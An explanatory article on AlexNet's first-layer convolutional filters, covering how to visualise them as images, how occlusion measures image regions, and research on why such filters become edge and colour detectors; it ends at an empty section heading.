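# Visualising convolutional network weights and measuring image regions by occlusion

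## How a convolutional network such as AlexNet classifies an image

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, that passes its input through a series of layers. Its convolutional layers slide small arrays of learned numbers, called weights, over the previous layer's output. In image classification, the input is a grid of pixels and the output is one score for each class, such as "leopard" or "cherry". Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many passes through a set of labelled images, until the right class tends to get a high score.

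The result is a very long list of numbers with no explanation attached. Two fairly simple ways to examine them are to draw some of the learned arrays as pictures, and to cover part of an image and measure how the scores change. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto in 2012, is a good network to try both on. The arrays in its first layer are large enough (11 by 11 pixels) for a person to make something out in them. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a lightly corrected reprint of the original paper, describes the design in full.

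### What one filter computes

A colour image enters the network as three stacked grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. AlexNet's preprocessing first subtracts the training-set average from every pixel, so an input value of zero represents the average and black becomes negative.

A filter (or kernel) is a small array of weights, a few pixels wide and high, that extends through all the channels it receives. The layer lays the filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the value underneath it, adds up the products, and adds one more learned number called the bias. That gives a single response. Then the filter moves along by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and the layer repeats the sum. AlexNet's first-layer filters are 11×11×3 and move with a stride of 4, so the response at row i and column j of the output is

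z(i, j) = b + Σ w(u, v, c) · x(4i + u, 4j + v, c)

where x is the image, w the filter's weights and b its bias. The sum runs over the three channels c and over u and v from 0 to 10, which makes 363 products for one response.

A filter's feature map is the grid of its responses across all positions. A layer with 96 filters produces 96 feature maps, which become the channels of the next layer's input. A unit is one output channel, treated as a single detector. The word "neuron" is ambiguous because some sources use it for a whole channel, while the 650,000 neurons in descriptions of AlexNet include each position in each map as a separate neuron.

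Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of course notes, has a one-dimensional filter with the weights 1, 0, −1 that is small enough to work through by hand. Slide it over the pixel values 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 and the responses are 0, 4, 4: nothing where the brightness is flat, and a positive number where it drops. Over 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 the responses are 0, −4, −4. AlexNet then applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: f(z) = max(0, z). After that step the little filter responds to drops in brightness and ignores rises. (Krizhevsky and colleagues chose ReLU for speed. In a small test network it reached 25% training error six times faster than tanh, an older S-shaped function.)

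Pooling layers follow some of the convolutional layers. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest response in each small window of a feature map, so the map shrinks and the exact position of the response is lost. Pooling layers have no weights. AlexNet uses 3×3 windows with a stride of 2, so neighbouring windows overlap.

Stacking layers widens the area of the image that a response depends on, called the response's receptive field. In the first layer, this is the 11×11-pixel patch under the filter. After pooling, it is 19×19 pixels. A second-layer filter spans 5×5 pooled responses, so each of its own responses depends on 51×51 pixels. Stanford CS231n uses "receptive field" for the size of the filter itself, which is the same as the area defined here only in the first layer.

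### The size of the first layer

The first layer has 96 filters, each with 11×11×3 = 363 weights. This gives 34,848 weights in total, or 34,944 parameters with the biases. The layer applies each filter at 55×55 positions on the image, so it outputs 55×55×96 = 290,400 responses.

The number of weights is small because every position in a feature map shares the same filter. Stanford CS231n calculates that with separate weights for each of the 290,400 responses, the first layer alone would need about 105.7 million parameters. Sharing is justified because an edge detector that is useful in one corner of a photograph should also be useful in the others. It also makes the layer practical to view, since 96 small pictures, rather than 290,400, show everything it has learned except the biases.

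### Why 224 pixels does not fit

The paper gives the input as 224×224 pixels, which has puzzled many readers. If the input is W pixels wide, the filter is F pixels wide, the stride is S, and the layer adds P pixels of zeros on each side, then the filter fits (W − F + 2P)/S + 1 times across the input. With a filter width of 11, a stride of 4 and no padding, a 224-pixel input gives (224 − 11)/4 + 1 = 54.25, which is impossible because the count must be a whole number. A 227-pixel input gives 55, the number in the paper's diagram. The 2017 reprint corrected the count of first-layer responses to 290,400, which is 55×55×96, but kept the input size as 224×224.

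Henry (2025), on a personal blog, calls the 224 a typo. Stanford CS231n guesses that Krizhevsky padded the image with three extra pixels and didn't mention it. (It would have to be three in total, since three on each side fails to divide as well.)

It seems more likely that both numbers are correct, with 224 being the width of the image and 227 the width the filters cover. The training program cut random 224×224 crops out of 256×256 images. Krizhevsky's own software, cuda-convnet, did not require the filters to fit the image exactly. According to its documentation, *LayerParams*, a convolutional layer applies each filter as many times as it takes "to cover the entire width" of the image, which amounts to rounding up the number of placements. On a 224-pixel image, the 54th placement ends at pixel 223 and leaves one pixel uncovered, so the layer needs a 55th, which ends at pixel 227, three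 pixels past the edge.

This is still an inference. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) recounts that Krizhevsky extended the software before training AlexNet on it, so the rule could have changed. Teaching material now mostly uses a 227-pixel input with no padding, as in Maji's (2026) lecture slides. The choice does not affect the filters.

### From pixels to 1,000 scores

AlexNet has eight layers with weights, five convolutional and three fully connected. In a fully connected layer, every unit has a weight for every output of the previous layer, so the layer's structure no longer depends on position in the image. The weight counts below exclude biases, and the last column gives the width of each response's receptive field in pixels.

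| Layer | Filters or units | Output | Weights | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 of 11×11×3, stride 4 | 55×55×96 | 34,848 | 11 |
| Max-pooling | 3×3, stride 2 | 27×27×96 | none | 19 |
| Convolution 2 | 256 of 5×5×48 | 27×27×256 | 307,200 | 51 |
| Max-pooling | 3×3, stride 2 | 13×13×256 | none | 67 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 of 3×3×256 | 13×13×384 | 884,736 | 99 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 of 3×3×192 | 13×13×384 | 663,552 | 131 |
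| Convolution 5 | 256 of 3×3×192 | 13×13×256 | 442,368 | 163 |
| Max-pooling | 3×3, stride 2 | 6×6×256 | none | 195 |
| Fully connected 6 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 37,748,736 | whole image |
| Fully connected 7 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | whole image |
| Fully connected 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,096,000 | whole image |

AlexNet has about 61 million parameters, which the paper gives as 60 million. Nearly all of them are in the last three layers. The sixth layer takes in the last pooled maps as one list of 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers, and its weights alone make up about 62% of the total. The five convolutional layers together hold under 4%, and the first layer, whose filters make the best pictures, holds about 0.06%. Parameter counts are a poor guide to importance, though. When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle convolutional layers, the network lost about 2 percentage points of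 accuracy on its first guess.

The second-layer filters in the table are only 48 deep, although the first layer produces 96 channels, because the network was too big for one graphics card (GPU). Its designers put half of each layer's filters on one card and half on another, and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth convolutional layers receive input only from the channels on their own card. Half the possible connections in these layers therefore don't exist, which matters when interpreting their weights.

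AlexNet applies local response normalisation after each of the first two convolutional layers, before pooling. This divides each response by a quantity that grows with the responses of a few neighbouring channels at the same position. A strong response in one channel therefore reduces the responses of its neighbours, so the output of each channel depends slightly on the weights of other filters as well as its own.

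The last layer's 1,000 outputs are the logits, one raw score per class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits s into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(m))

with the sum over all 1,000 classes m. Softmax ties the classes together. Suppose there were only three, with logits 4, 2 and 1. Their probabilities come out at about 84%, 11% and 4%. Now let the second logit fall to 0 while the others stay put: the first class rises to 94%, although its own score has not moved at all. So an experimenter who covers part of an image and sees the probability of "leopard" go up can't tell from that alone whether the leopard score rose or the score of some rival fell.

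### Training and the 2012 result

The training data came from ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million labelled photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. The annual competition built on it used 1,000 of those categories, with about 1.2 million training images. At each training step, the network processed 128 images, and every weight was adjusted slightly in the direction that raised the log-probability of the correct labels. This objective has no term for detecting edges, colours or objects, or for producing filters that a person could interpret.

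Krizhevsky ran about 90 passes through the images, which took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards with 3 GB of memory each. According to Hsu, the computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. During training, the first two fully connected layers also used dropout, which sets each unit's output to zero with probability one half so that no unit can rely on particular others. Dropout is turned off after training, so the same pixels always give the same scores. If an experimenter changes the pixels, any change in the scores is therefore due to the change in the pixels.

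The competition ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among the five labels to which the model gave the highest probabilities. ImageNet lists the Toronto team's winning entry at 15.3% and the runner-up at 26.2%. The runner-up combined several classifiers built on hand-designed image features, and the large gap did a lot to move computer vision towards learned features. Krizhevsky and colleagues note that deeper networks had cut the error by a further factor of three by 2015.

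The winning error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, not from the single network in the table. Two of the seven had an extra convolutional layer and were first trained on the larger ImageNet collection. When the team used only the supplied training data, its error rate was 16.4%. A single AlexNet, the kind of network whose filters people visualise, had an error rate of 18.2% on the validation images.

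The name "AlexNet" can refer to more than one network. Hsu points out that many code repositories with that name are recreations from the paper, not the original 2012 program, which the Computer History Museum released in 2025. In *Does AlexNet Architecture match the paper definition?*, a post on the PyTorch forum, Pablo points out that the PyTorch version has 64 first-layer filters while the original has 96, so a picture of "AlexNet's filters" with 64 tiles doesn't come from the original network.

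### Reading the weights and changing the image

Once training stops, the network's weights, including the 34,848 in the first layer, stay the same for every image. Drawing the first-layer weights therefore requires no photograph. The drawing shows mostly stripes, edges and blobs of colour, and it describes an operation that the network performs on every image.

The weights alone don't show which part of a particular photograph produced a high score. Krizhevsky and colleagues print AlexNet's top predictions for eight test images and remark that in two of them, labelled "grille" and "cherry", it is unclear what the picture is meant to show. If the network gives such a picture a high score for "cherry", the part of the picture responsible depends on which filters responded, where they responded, and which of those responses got through the ReLU and pooling steps. All of these change from one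 image to the next.

Occlusion addresses that second question by experiment. The experimenter covers a patch of the image, runs the altered image through the unchanged network, and compares the score for one chosen class with the original score. The result applies only to that image and that class. Another photograph needs its own measurements, and on the same photograph the patches that matter for "cherry" may not be the ones that matter for "grille". Occlusion requires no access to the weights, so someone who can only submit images and read the scores can still use it. However, it doesn't identify the filters responsible, because a patch that halves the score for "cherry" when covered may have activated a few of the first layer's 96 filters or nearly all of them.

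## Showing first-layer filters as images

A first-layer filter in AlexNet is 11 pixels wide, 11 pixels high and three channels deep, the same shape as a small colour image. Each position holds three weights, one each for red, green and blue, so a program can treat them as a colour and draw the filter directly.

Showing each filter as a single colour image stops working in the second layer, where filters have 48 channels but a screen pixel has only three colour values. In the lecture slides *Looking at parameters*, Fleuret draws each channel of a second-layer filter as a separate small grey image, and finds it difficult to tell from these what the unit does. The channels also no longer represent colours. Each second-layer weight multiplies the response of a first-layer filter, so the weight means little unless the reader knows what that filter detects.

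### From weights to a picture

The procedure for the first layer is short:

1. Read the weights from the trained network. For AlexNet this is an array of 96 × 3 × 11 × 11 numbers (filter, channel, row, column).
2. Reorder the array so that the red, green and blue weights for each position sit together.
3. Rescale the weights to the range a screen can display, usually 0 to 255.
4. Enlarge each filter, since 11 pixels is tiny, and lay out the 96 pictures in a grid.

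The third step needs some thought. Weights are small numbers of either sign, and a screen can't display a negative brightness. One common formula makes the lowest weight black and the highest white:

p = 255 × (w − min) / (max − min)

Another keeps zero in the middle, with M as the largest weight in absolute value:

p = 127.5 + 127.5 × w / M

Images made with the second formula are easier to read because a weight of zero is always mid-grey. Under the first formula, the shade for zero depends on the range of the weights. If they run from −0.1 to 0.3, zero becomes about 64, a dark grey that a viewer could easily mistake for a negative weight.

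Either formula can take its extremes from each filter separately or from all 96 together. Suppose filter A's weights run from −0.2 to 0.2 and filter B's from −0.002 to 0.002. With joint scaling, A runs from black to white, but B gets only the grey levels from about 126 to 129, so it looks blank even if its weights form perfect stripes. With separate scaling, the stripes become visible, but the picture no longer shows that A's weights are a hundred times larger. Separate scaling also turns the leftover random weights of an unused filter into brightly coloured noise, so the filter can look like one the network uses.

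A filter that looks faint when all the filters are scaled together may still be important, because the second layer can multiply its responses by large weights. A simple solution is to scale each filter separately and print the size of its weights underneath. The usual measure is the root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared weight.

A smaller mistake is to scale the red, green and blue grids separately, which distorts the colours. A filter with large red weights and tiny blue ones then looks as if both mattered equally. Some software stores the channels in blue, green, red order, and displaying them as red, green, blue swaps red and blue in every tile. Enlarging the tiles with a smoothing method blurs neighbouring weights together and can hide noise, which is one of the things people look for in these images. Repeating each pixel as a solid block avoids this blurring.

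### The filter as a template

Stacking three copies of the one-dimensional filter 1, 0, −1 gives a 3×3 filter for vertical edges. Its picture has a white column on the left, a grey one in the middle and a black one on the right. The table gives its response to five patches of a single-channel image, with a bias of zero. Pixel values are differences from the average, so 40 means 40 levels brighter than average.

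| Patch | Pixel values, row by row | Response | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching edge | 40, 0, −40 in every row | 240 | 240 |
| Uniform | 40, 40, 40 in every row | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed edge | −40, 0, 40 in every row | −240 | 0 |
| Faint matching edge | 10, 0, −10 in every row | 60 | 60 |
| Strong diagonal edge | 100, 100, 0; then 100, 0, −100; then 0, −100, −100 | 400 | 400 |

Each row of the matching patch contributes 1 × 40 + 0 × 0 + (−1) × (−40) = 80, and three rows make 240. The uniform patch gives zero because the filter's weights add up to zero. If the left column of weights were 1.5 instead of 1, the uniform patch would give 60, and the filter would respond to plain brightness as well as to edges. The reversed edge gives −240, which ReLU turns into zero. Detecting that edge too requires a second filter with the signs flipped. Trained networks often contain such pairs, which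 look like the same pattern with black and white swapped.

A filter is a template in the sense that it responds most to a patch that looks like its own picture. This holds only among patches of the same overall strength, as the formula for the response makes clear:

z = b + ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos φ

Here ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the weights and the patch (each the square root of the sum of the squared numbers), and φ is the angle between them. The cosine measures how well the patterns match and reaches 1 when the patch is proportional to the weights. The diagonal edge in the table matches less well than the first patch, with a cosine of 2/3, but its contrast is 2.5 times higher, so the filter's response is 400 instead of 240. A strong response from a vertical-edge filter therefore doesn't prove that the patch contains a vertical edge.

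Colour works the same way. A position with weights of 0.1 for red, 0 for green and −0.1 for blue appears orange if 0.1 is the largest weight. More red at that point raises the response, and more blue lowers it. If the three weights are equal at every position, the filter appears in shades of grey, and its response depends only on the sum of red, green and blue at each position.

### Stripes, edges and blobs

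Krizhevsky and colleagues print AlexNet's 96 filters in one figure, with the 48 from one graphics card above the 48 from the other. Many respond to stripes or edges of a particular angle and width, and others are blobs of colour. Among the filters in Fleuret's notes on a later version of AlexNet, one has a round green spot on red, another has a diagonal red strip on blue, and several are plain stripe patterns.

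The striped filters, which fade out towards the sides of the window, look a lot like Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a sine wave under a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, envelope. Alekseev and Bobe (2019), in *GaborNet*, use this form:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²) × cos(ωx′ + ψ)

x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ

y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ

The paper misprints the first sine in its formula for y′ as a cosine. The angle θ sets the wave's direction, and the stripes lie at right angles to it. The frequency ω sets their spacing, with one full cycle every 2π/ω pixels, and σ sets how quickly they fade. The phase ψ shifts the wave under the envelope. Setting ψ = 0 gives a bright stripe in the centre with a dark one on each side, and ψ = π/2 gives an edge, dark on one side and bright on the other.

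Alekseev and Bobe initialise their filters with eight angles, 22.5 degrees apart, and five stripe spacings from 4 to 16 pixels, with σ at about half the spacing. At a spacing of 16 pixels, less than one cycle fits into an 11-pixel window, so the filter looks like a single broad edge or a blob, even though it has the same formula as a filter with fine stripes.

They then trained AlexNet on ImageNet with a first layer that could contain only Gabor functions. Training could adjust the parameters of each function but not the individual weights. After 90 passes through the images, this network's top prediction was correct for 56.0% of test images, against 56.7% for a normal AlexNet. Gabor functions can evidently do nearly everything the first layer needs to do. The result is weaker evidence about the shape of ordinary filters, because the later layers could adapt to the constraint throughout training.

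The Gabor formula describes one grid of weights, but a colour filter has three. Most filters can probably be approximated by one pattern in one colour. *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation* (2014) describes a test on a first layer of 96 filters, each 7×7 pixels. The researchers replaced each filter with a single spatial pattern in a single colour, and let the filters share a small set of colours. Classification performance dropped by less than 1%, and the layer ran 2 to 2.5 times faster. In AlexNet itself, the first-layer units that respond to colour are broadly tuned to two directions in colour space, according to *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network*.

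### Why one card got the colours

The filters on AlexNet's first GPU are largely colour-agnostic, and those on the second are largely colour-specific. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that this split appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although which GPU had which kind of filter could vary. They attribute the split to the restricted connections between the two halves of the network, which are not connected until the third layer.

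This explains how the halves could develop differently, but not why they split by colour. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) suggest a feedback loop. If the first-layer filters on one card happen to respond slightly more to colour, the second-layer filters on that card receive more colour information and come to rely on it. Training then favours even more colour filters in the first layer. They offer this as an intuition, but they found the split itself to be very reliable. It recurred when they retrained AlexNet, when they divided the first few layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

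To find out why the filters divide by colour, they examined InceptionV1, an image classifier whose first two convolutional layers are not divided. They applied singular value decomposition, a method that finds the strongest patterns in a table of numbers, to the absolute values of the weights between those layers. The strongest pattern separated colour filters from black-and-white ones. The two kinds therefore tend to connect to different second-layer filters even in undivided layers, so separating them presumably cuts fewer important connections than any other division would.

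The second-strongest pattern appeared to be frequency, which suggests that a network with more than two branches would also divide by frequency. Voss and colleagues trained a small network with four branches and found roughly this division. One branch had fine black-and-white patterns, one had medium patterns that were mostly black and white, one had medium colour patterns, and one had broad colour patterns. This is only one network, but a loop that picked its dividing line at random would be unlikely to produce this result.

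Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, work out some of the mathematics for a simpler case, in which the outputs v₁, v₂ and so on of several parallel branches add up to the network's output f. If L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, then the gradient for a weight w in branch k is

∂L/∂w = (∂vₖ/∂w) · (∂L/∂f)

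The second factor is the same for every branch, and it shrinks to almost nothing once the whole network gets an example right. So if one branch learns an example early, the others are barely trained on it. Brokman and Gilboa trained a network with 16 branches on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some branches specialised in particular classes, while others produced almost no output. Two branches split the same animals between them, with one more confident about close-ups of heads and the other about whole bodies.

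AlexNet fits this explanation reasonably well, since each third-layer filter sums contributions from both GPUs. But the equation gives no reason to divide the work by colour rather than in some other way, so the InceptionV1 weights are still the best evidence for that part of the explanation.

Dividing the filters into separate groups doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. In *Deep Roots*, Ioannou (2017) compared versions of AlexNet with different numbers of filter groups, including one with no groups. Versions with a moderate number of groups had far fewer parameters and about the same error.

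### The 64-filter version

Many pictures labelled "AlexNet" in teaching material have 64 filters and no colour split. Lecture slides by Selvaraju (*Visualizing CNNs*), Krishna and Pratt (2024), and Maji all give the first layer as 64 filters of 11×11×3. These filters come from a later network, which Krizhevsky describes as a minor variation on the 2012 winner in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (2014). It has one column of layers instead of two, and its convolutional layers have 64, 192, 384, 384 and 256 filters, according to a footnote in that paper.

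The machine-learning library PyTorch bases its 64-filter AlexNet on this version, according to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet*, but PyTorch's fourth layer has 256 filters instead of 384. The 64 filters include the same kinds of stripes and colour blobs as the original 96, but they aren't split into a grey half and a colour half because the network has only one column.

### Spotting faults in the picture

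Well-trained first layers usually have smooth filters, so viewing them as images is an easy way to check training. Speckled filters, whose weights change abruptly from one pixel to the next, often mean that training stopped too early, but can also mean that regularisation was too weak. Regularisation discourages a network from fitting accidental details of its training images. AlexNet uses a form called weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step.

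A dead filter no longer contributes to the network's output. The usual cause is a learning rate that is too high, which makes each training step change the weights too much. A single step can leave a filter with a negative response to every patch of every image. ReLU then outputs zero everywhere, so small changes to the filter's weights don't affect the output. The gradient is therefore zero, and training can't repair the filter.

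Weight decay keeps shrinking a dead filter's weights after the filter stops learning. AlexNet began training with a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a momentum of 0.9. Because momentum carries 90% of each step over into the next, it makes a constant update about ten times as large. A dead filter's weights therefore shrink by about 0.01 × 0.0005 × 10 = 0.00005 of their size per step. One pass through the images takes roughly 9,400 steps, so the weights shrink by about 37% per pass and are down to about 1% of their original size after ten passes, provided the filter stays dead and the settings stay the same. The filter will then look like a blank tile if all the filters are scaled jointly, but if each is scaled separately, it will still show the pattern it had when it stopped learning and could pass for a working filter. Running a large set of images through the network and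 checking whether the filter's feature map is always zero will show whether it is dead.

The opposite problem is a filter that grows too large. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a network similar to AlexNet and saw a few first-layer filters come to dominate the rest. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel values it multiplies, and theirs ran from roughly −128 to 128, so the weights could grow quickly. Their solution was to limit each filter's RMS weight to 0.1 and scale the whole filter back whenever it went over:

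w ← w × 0.1 / RMS(w), if RMS(w) > 0.1

This renormalisation weakens the filter without changing its pattern. Zeiler and Fergus call it crucial, especially in the first layer. When all the filters are scaled together for display, a dominant filter appears as the one vivid tile among grey ones, but scaling each filter separately hides its dominance.

A lack of edge filters may not be a fault. *Detecting Colorized Images via Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network that distinguishes ordinary photographs from artificially coloured ones. Almost all its first-layer filters are sensitive to colour and have no apparent orientation, which makes sense for that task. In *Learning to See by Moving* (2015), networks with AlexNet's first five layers learned to work out how a camera had moved between frames, and most of their first-layer filters were also colour detectors. The network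 trained on images with more buildings and cars developed more edge detectors. Missing edge filters are a warning sign only if other networks trained for the same task on similar images normally have them.

### From 11×11 filters to 7×7

Zeiler and Fergus also inspected AlexNet's filters and found problems. The first layer had very fine patterns and very broad ones, with little in between, and some filters looked dead. For the second layer, they used a deconvnet, which projects a chosen activation back to pixel space through the network's filters. The resulting images contained aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling too coarsely. They attributed this aliasing to the first layer's stride of 4.

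Aliasing makes a wheel on film seem to turn backwards. If an image has stripes 5 pixels apart and a filter moves across it one pixel at a time, the response rises and falls once every 5 pixels. With a stride of 4, the network records the response only at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. These fall at 0, 4/5, 3/5, 2/5, 1/5 and 0 of the way through a cycle, so the recorded responses go through one cycle backwards over 20 pixels. The second layer therefore receives a broad pattern that isn't in the image. To avoid this, the stripes have to be more than two strides apart, or more than 8 pixels with a stride of 4 and 4 pixels with a stride of 2.

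Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to 7×7 pixels and the stride to 2. The smaller filters cut the first layer from 34,848 weights to 14,112, but the shorter stride meant applying each filter at about four times as many positions. The new filters were more distinctive, fewer of them were dead, and the aliasing in the second-layer images disappeared. Error rates on the ImageNet validation images also fell. All the figures below are for single networks.

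| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, original figures | 40.7% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, Zeiler and Fergus's replication | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

The replication is the right baseline because the same people trained both networks, but the drop in error from 18.1% to 16.5% can't be credited to the first-layer filters alone. Their size and stride both changed, and the second layer's stride went from 1 to 2. The redesigned network also restored connections in the later convolutional layers that AlexNet lacked because it was split across two GPUs. The paper describes the renormalisation for the new network but doesn't say whether the replication had it. It also doesn't indicate how much the error varies between training runs.

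The restored connections probably matter least, since the number of groups had little effect on the error in Ioannou's comparison. But changes beyond the first layer can affect the error. When Zeiler and Fergus widened the third, fourth and fifth layers of the new network and left the first unchanged, the top-5 error fell again, from 16.5% to 16.0%. They don't report a network with 7×7 filters at a stride of 4, or one with 11×11 filters at a stride of 2. Either would have helped to separate the effect of filter size from that of stride.

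## Why first-layer filters become edge and colour detectors

AlexNet was trained only to label images correctly, yet its first-layer filters came to look mostly like stripes, edges and blobs of colour. Such filters may help a network recognise objects. They may instead reflect the statistics of photographs, in which case almost any method that learns from photographs would find them. Or gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, may tend to produce them whatever the task.

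These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things. If the filters form because they help recognition, they should not form when the labels are meaningless. If they come from the photographs, a method that uses no labels should produce them too. Researchers had tested the second prediction well before AlexNet.

### Edge filters without labels

Sparse coding describes each image patch as a sum of patterns from a fixed set, using as few of them as possible. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, started from random patterns φᵢ and adjusted them to minimise

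E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + μ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

Here I is the patch, aᵢ is the amount of pattern i in it, σ is a scaling constant and μ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises spreading the reconstruction over many patterns, with S(a) = log(1 + a²) as one choice. With σ = 1, a single coefficient of 2 gives a sum of log 5, or about 1.6, while four coefficients of 1, whose squares have the same total, give 4 log 2, or about 2.8.

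Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16×16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery. After about 400,000 patches, nearly all the patterns were localised (confined to a small area), oriented, and limited to a narrow range of stripe widths. The method doesn't force edges onto the data. It learned isolated pixels from artificial images made of a few isolated pixels, and it learned full-patch stripes from images made of those.

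Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method, does not produce edge detectors from the same photographs. It finds the directions in which patches vary most, and these turn out to be waves that extend across the whole patch. Any patch is a sum of waves, and an edge appears where waves of many widths line up. PCA misses edges because its results depend only on correlations between pairs of pixels, which determine how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up.

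Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, demonstrated the loss with a picture of squiggly lines. They generated a new image that matched the picture's statistics for every pair of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, and the lines disappeared. An image that matched the statistics of whole 3×3 blocks kept the lines, even though the blocks are much smaller than the 8-pixel range.

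Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for filters whose responses are as statistically independent of one another as possible, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. In *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on 17,595 patches from four greyscale scenes. Of the 144 filters it learned, 106 were oriented, 37 were small checkerboards and one measured average brightness.

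The exact training objective doesn't seem to matter much for learning edge filters. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation* (2016) recasts sparse coding and ICA as versions of one learning rule, and reports that a broad class of such rules produces oriented filters from natural images. So photographs contain enough structure to produce edge filters without labels. But these methods' objectives all favour sparse or independent responses, and AlexNet's objective has no term that does this.

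### The comparison with visual cortex

Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mammals. Each responds to light and dark at a particular place and angle, much as a striped filter does. Sparse coding and ICA were attempts to explain these cells, and Olshausen and Field compared their patterns with measurements of the cells. The patterns covered an average range of 1.1 octaves in stripe frequency (an octave is a factor of two), compared with about 1.5 for the cells. They were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for the cells.

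*Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, by van Hateren and van der Schaaf, is a larger comparison that used 4,212 photographs and recordings from macaque monkeys. The ICA filters matched the cells well in orientation tuning, frequency range, length and length-to-width ratio. For length, only the shape of the distribution can be compared, because the researchers rescaled the filters to fit. Stripe width did not match. Nearly all the ICA filters had stripes close to the finest the pixel grid allowed, while the cells covered a much broader range. According to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*, Ringach also found important structural differences between macaque cells and ICA components.

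Animals raised with abnormal visual input provide a more demanding test of the explanation, which must predict how their cells change. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, simulated six such conditions with three sparse coding models. All three reproduced the observed changes about equally well. This supports a role for image statistics but doesn't show which learning rule the brain uses. Hunt and colleagues describe the cause of normal development as still controversial.

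AlexNet's filters therefore probably resemble simple cells because both adapted to similar images. This resemblance is weak evidence that the network as a whole works like a brain. Training doesn't reliably bring a network closer to V1. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), networks with random weights matched human brain scans from V1 slightly better than networks trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10. The difference in score was 0.034, with an interval of 0.021 to 0.046.

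### Random labels and random filters

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested whether the recognition task explains the filters learned in the first layer. Two networks can learn similar filters in a different order or at a different scale, so they compared whole sets of filters. They used the energy profile, which measures how sensitive a set is to each kind of variation in the training images.

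To compute it, they take patches of the same size as the filters and find the patches' principal components u₁, u₂ and so on. For natural images these are roughly waves, from coarse to fine. With K filters w₁ to w_K, the profile's value for component i is eᵢ, where

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σ (wₖ · uᵢ)²

Two networks count as similar if their profiles are highly correlated. The table gives the results for VGG11, a convolutional network with 11 layers of weights, on three sets of photographs. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and CelebA contains celebrity faces. ResNet18 is a network with a different architecture from VGG11.

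| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Before and after training, true labels | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| Before and after training, random labels | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

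All the trained networks were most sensitive to waves of intermediate width, whereas random starting weights have a nearly flat sensitivity profile. The low correlations in the last two rows are weaker evidence than they appear, because a flat profile has little variation to correlate with anything, so the high correlations are the important result.

The random-label runs are hard to reconcile with the idea that first-layer filters form because they help the network recognise objects. If every training image has an arbitrary label, the network can only memorise the images, so a filter that picks out the outlines of cats has no special value. Yet the first layer developed nearly the same profile as it did with true labels.

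Chowers and Weiss also trained VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10 with the first layer frozen at its random starting weights. The deep networks did about as well as fully trained ones on both training and validation images. The later layers evidently compensated for the random filters.

Managing without good first-layer filters may be easier on CIFAR-10 than on AlexNet's task. The CIFAR-10 filters were 3×3×3, so each patch contained only 27 numbers, and 64 random filters can preserve nearly all of that information. AlexNet's 96 filters each take in 363 numbers, so a random set would leave far more work for the later layers. The frozen-layer result therefore shows that good first-layer filters are unnecessary in one fairly easy case. The random-label result is stronger because it held on all three sets of images.

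### How gradient descent approaches whitening

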